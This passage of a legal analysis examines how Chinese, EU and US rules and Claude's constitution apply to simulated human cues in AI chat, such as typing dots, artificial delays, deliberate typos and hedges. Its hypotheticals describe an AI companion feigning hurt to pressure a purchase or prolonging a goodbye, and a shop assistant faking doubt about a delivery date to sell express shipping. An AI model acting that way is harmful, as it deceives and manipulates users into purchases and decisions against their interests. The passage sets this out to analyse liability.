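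These rules could apply to a timing cue. Suppose a companion app asks a user to buy a premium subscription and, when the user declines, shows typing dots for a full minute to seem hurt. If this pressures the user into a purchase they can't afford, the pause could be part of prohibited manipulation even though the user knows the companion is an AI. Another article requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not prolong the conversation to keep them there. That could cover a long row of dots after "goodnight", whatever the user believes about them.

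Article 8 prohibits a false sign of effort only if it causes an unreasonable decision and harm to the user's interests. An AI companion that pauses for nine seconds to make a poem seem more thoughtful probably causes neither.

The measures also require a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents this as a safeguard for users who show signs of dependence, but the article in the measures applies it to all users. The law firm also thinks the measures are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad.

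The measures' own fines are small. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if it endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order the service to close, which would worry a large company more. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that other jurisdictions have also been acting against harms from companion chatbots.

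### Consumer law

The rules that best fit the shop's chat are in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states apply through national law. It prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. The Commission's AI guidelines confirm that the directive still applies alongside Article 50.

A practice can be misleading under the directive even if every statement is correct. Its overall presentation only has to be likely to deceive the average consumer about one of the listed matters and to lead them to make a decision about a purchase that they wouldn't otherwise have made. Delivery is one of those matters, so a decorative hedge about a delivery date falls well within the directive's scope.

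Suppose the order record lists Friday as a firm date, but the assistant writes "i think it ships friday" and then offers guaranteed express delivery for €6. A customer who needs the parcel may pay for express because the ordinary date sounds doubtful. Although "i think" is not an outright falsehood, the presentation gives a false impression of the delivery and helps sell the upgrade. Disclosing that the assistant is an AI would be a poor defence, because the customer's mistake has nothing to do with who wrote the message.

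A shop can mislead customers under the directive without intending to. In 2013, the Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian travel agency, Team4 Travel, whose brochure described some hotels as available exclusively through the agency. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but had given rooms to a competitor without telling the agency. The court held that a practice that meets the directive's test for misleading consumers is unfair even if the trader acted with professional care. A shop that kept the hedging because it raised express sales, without asking why, could therefore be misleading customers under the directive. The directive is closer here to the functional definition of deception than to the traditional one.

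The artificial wait is a weaker case. The customer has to infer from it that the assistant checked the order, and then base a purchase decision on that inference. If the assistant did open the record and the date is right, it would be hard to show that five extra seconds changed anything. If it never opened the record and a customer bought a gift relying on an invented date, the shop's main problem would be the date, though the false appearance of a search would make that problem worse.

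American law has a similar general rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

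The FTC has also treated displays as deceptive because of what they suggest. Its 2022 report on dark patterns includes the baseless countdown timer, which resets or disappears when it reaches zero. The timer falsely suggests urgency, much as the shop's dots falsely suggest work, but it is more serious because it directly pressures shoppers to buy at once.

Europe's Digital Services Act also bans deceptive interface design, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and only for practices that the 2005 directive doesn't already cover. For a shop selling its own goods, the directive would normally apply instead.

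### Three sets of rules applied to the chat

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU and its assistant runs on Claude. The assistant has said "I'm an AI", a timer has delayed a finished answer, and the order record gives Friday as a firm date. The table shows how the disclosure duty, consumer law and Anthropic's constitution would probably apply to each cue.

| Cue | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | *Claude's Constitution* |
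|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-second wait with dots | Not covered | Covered if the apparent search is likely to change a purchase decision | Not covered if the shop's software adds it |
| "chekc" and "*check" | Covered only if they confuse the customer about whether it is an AI | Unlikely to matter to a purchase | Unclear, since they may pass as part of a persona |
| Lowercase | Same as the typo, but less likely to confuse | Not covered | Allowed as a style |
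| "hmm" | Same as the typo | Unlikely to matter on its own | Unclear, for the same reason as the typo |
| "i think" | Not covered | Covered if the false doubt is likely to change a purchase decision | Conflicts with calibration |

The results differ because the rules protect different things. The AI Act protects the customer's knowledge of whether a person or an AI is replying, so a deliberate typo matters more under it than a false hedge. Consumer law protects decisions about purchases, so simulated typing is mostly irrelevant to it, but even a two-word expression of false doubt could be a violation. Anthropic's rules cover the model's own conduct, but not what the surrounding software does.

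A hedge would also be the easiest cue for an authority to investigate, because the evidence is in the transcripts and order records. An investigator would need the server logs or the timer setting to show that a timer had caused the eight-second wait, and would need some reason to ask for them.
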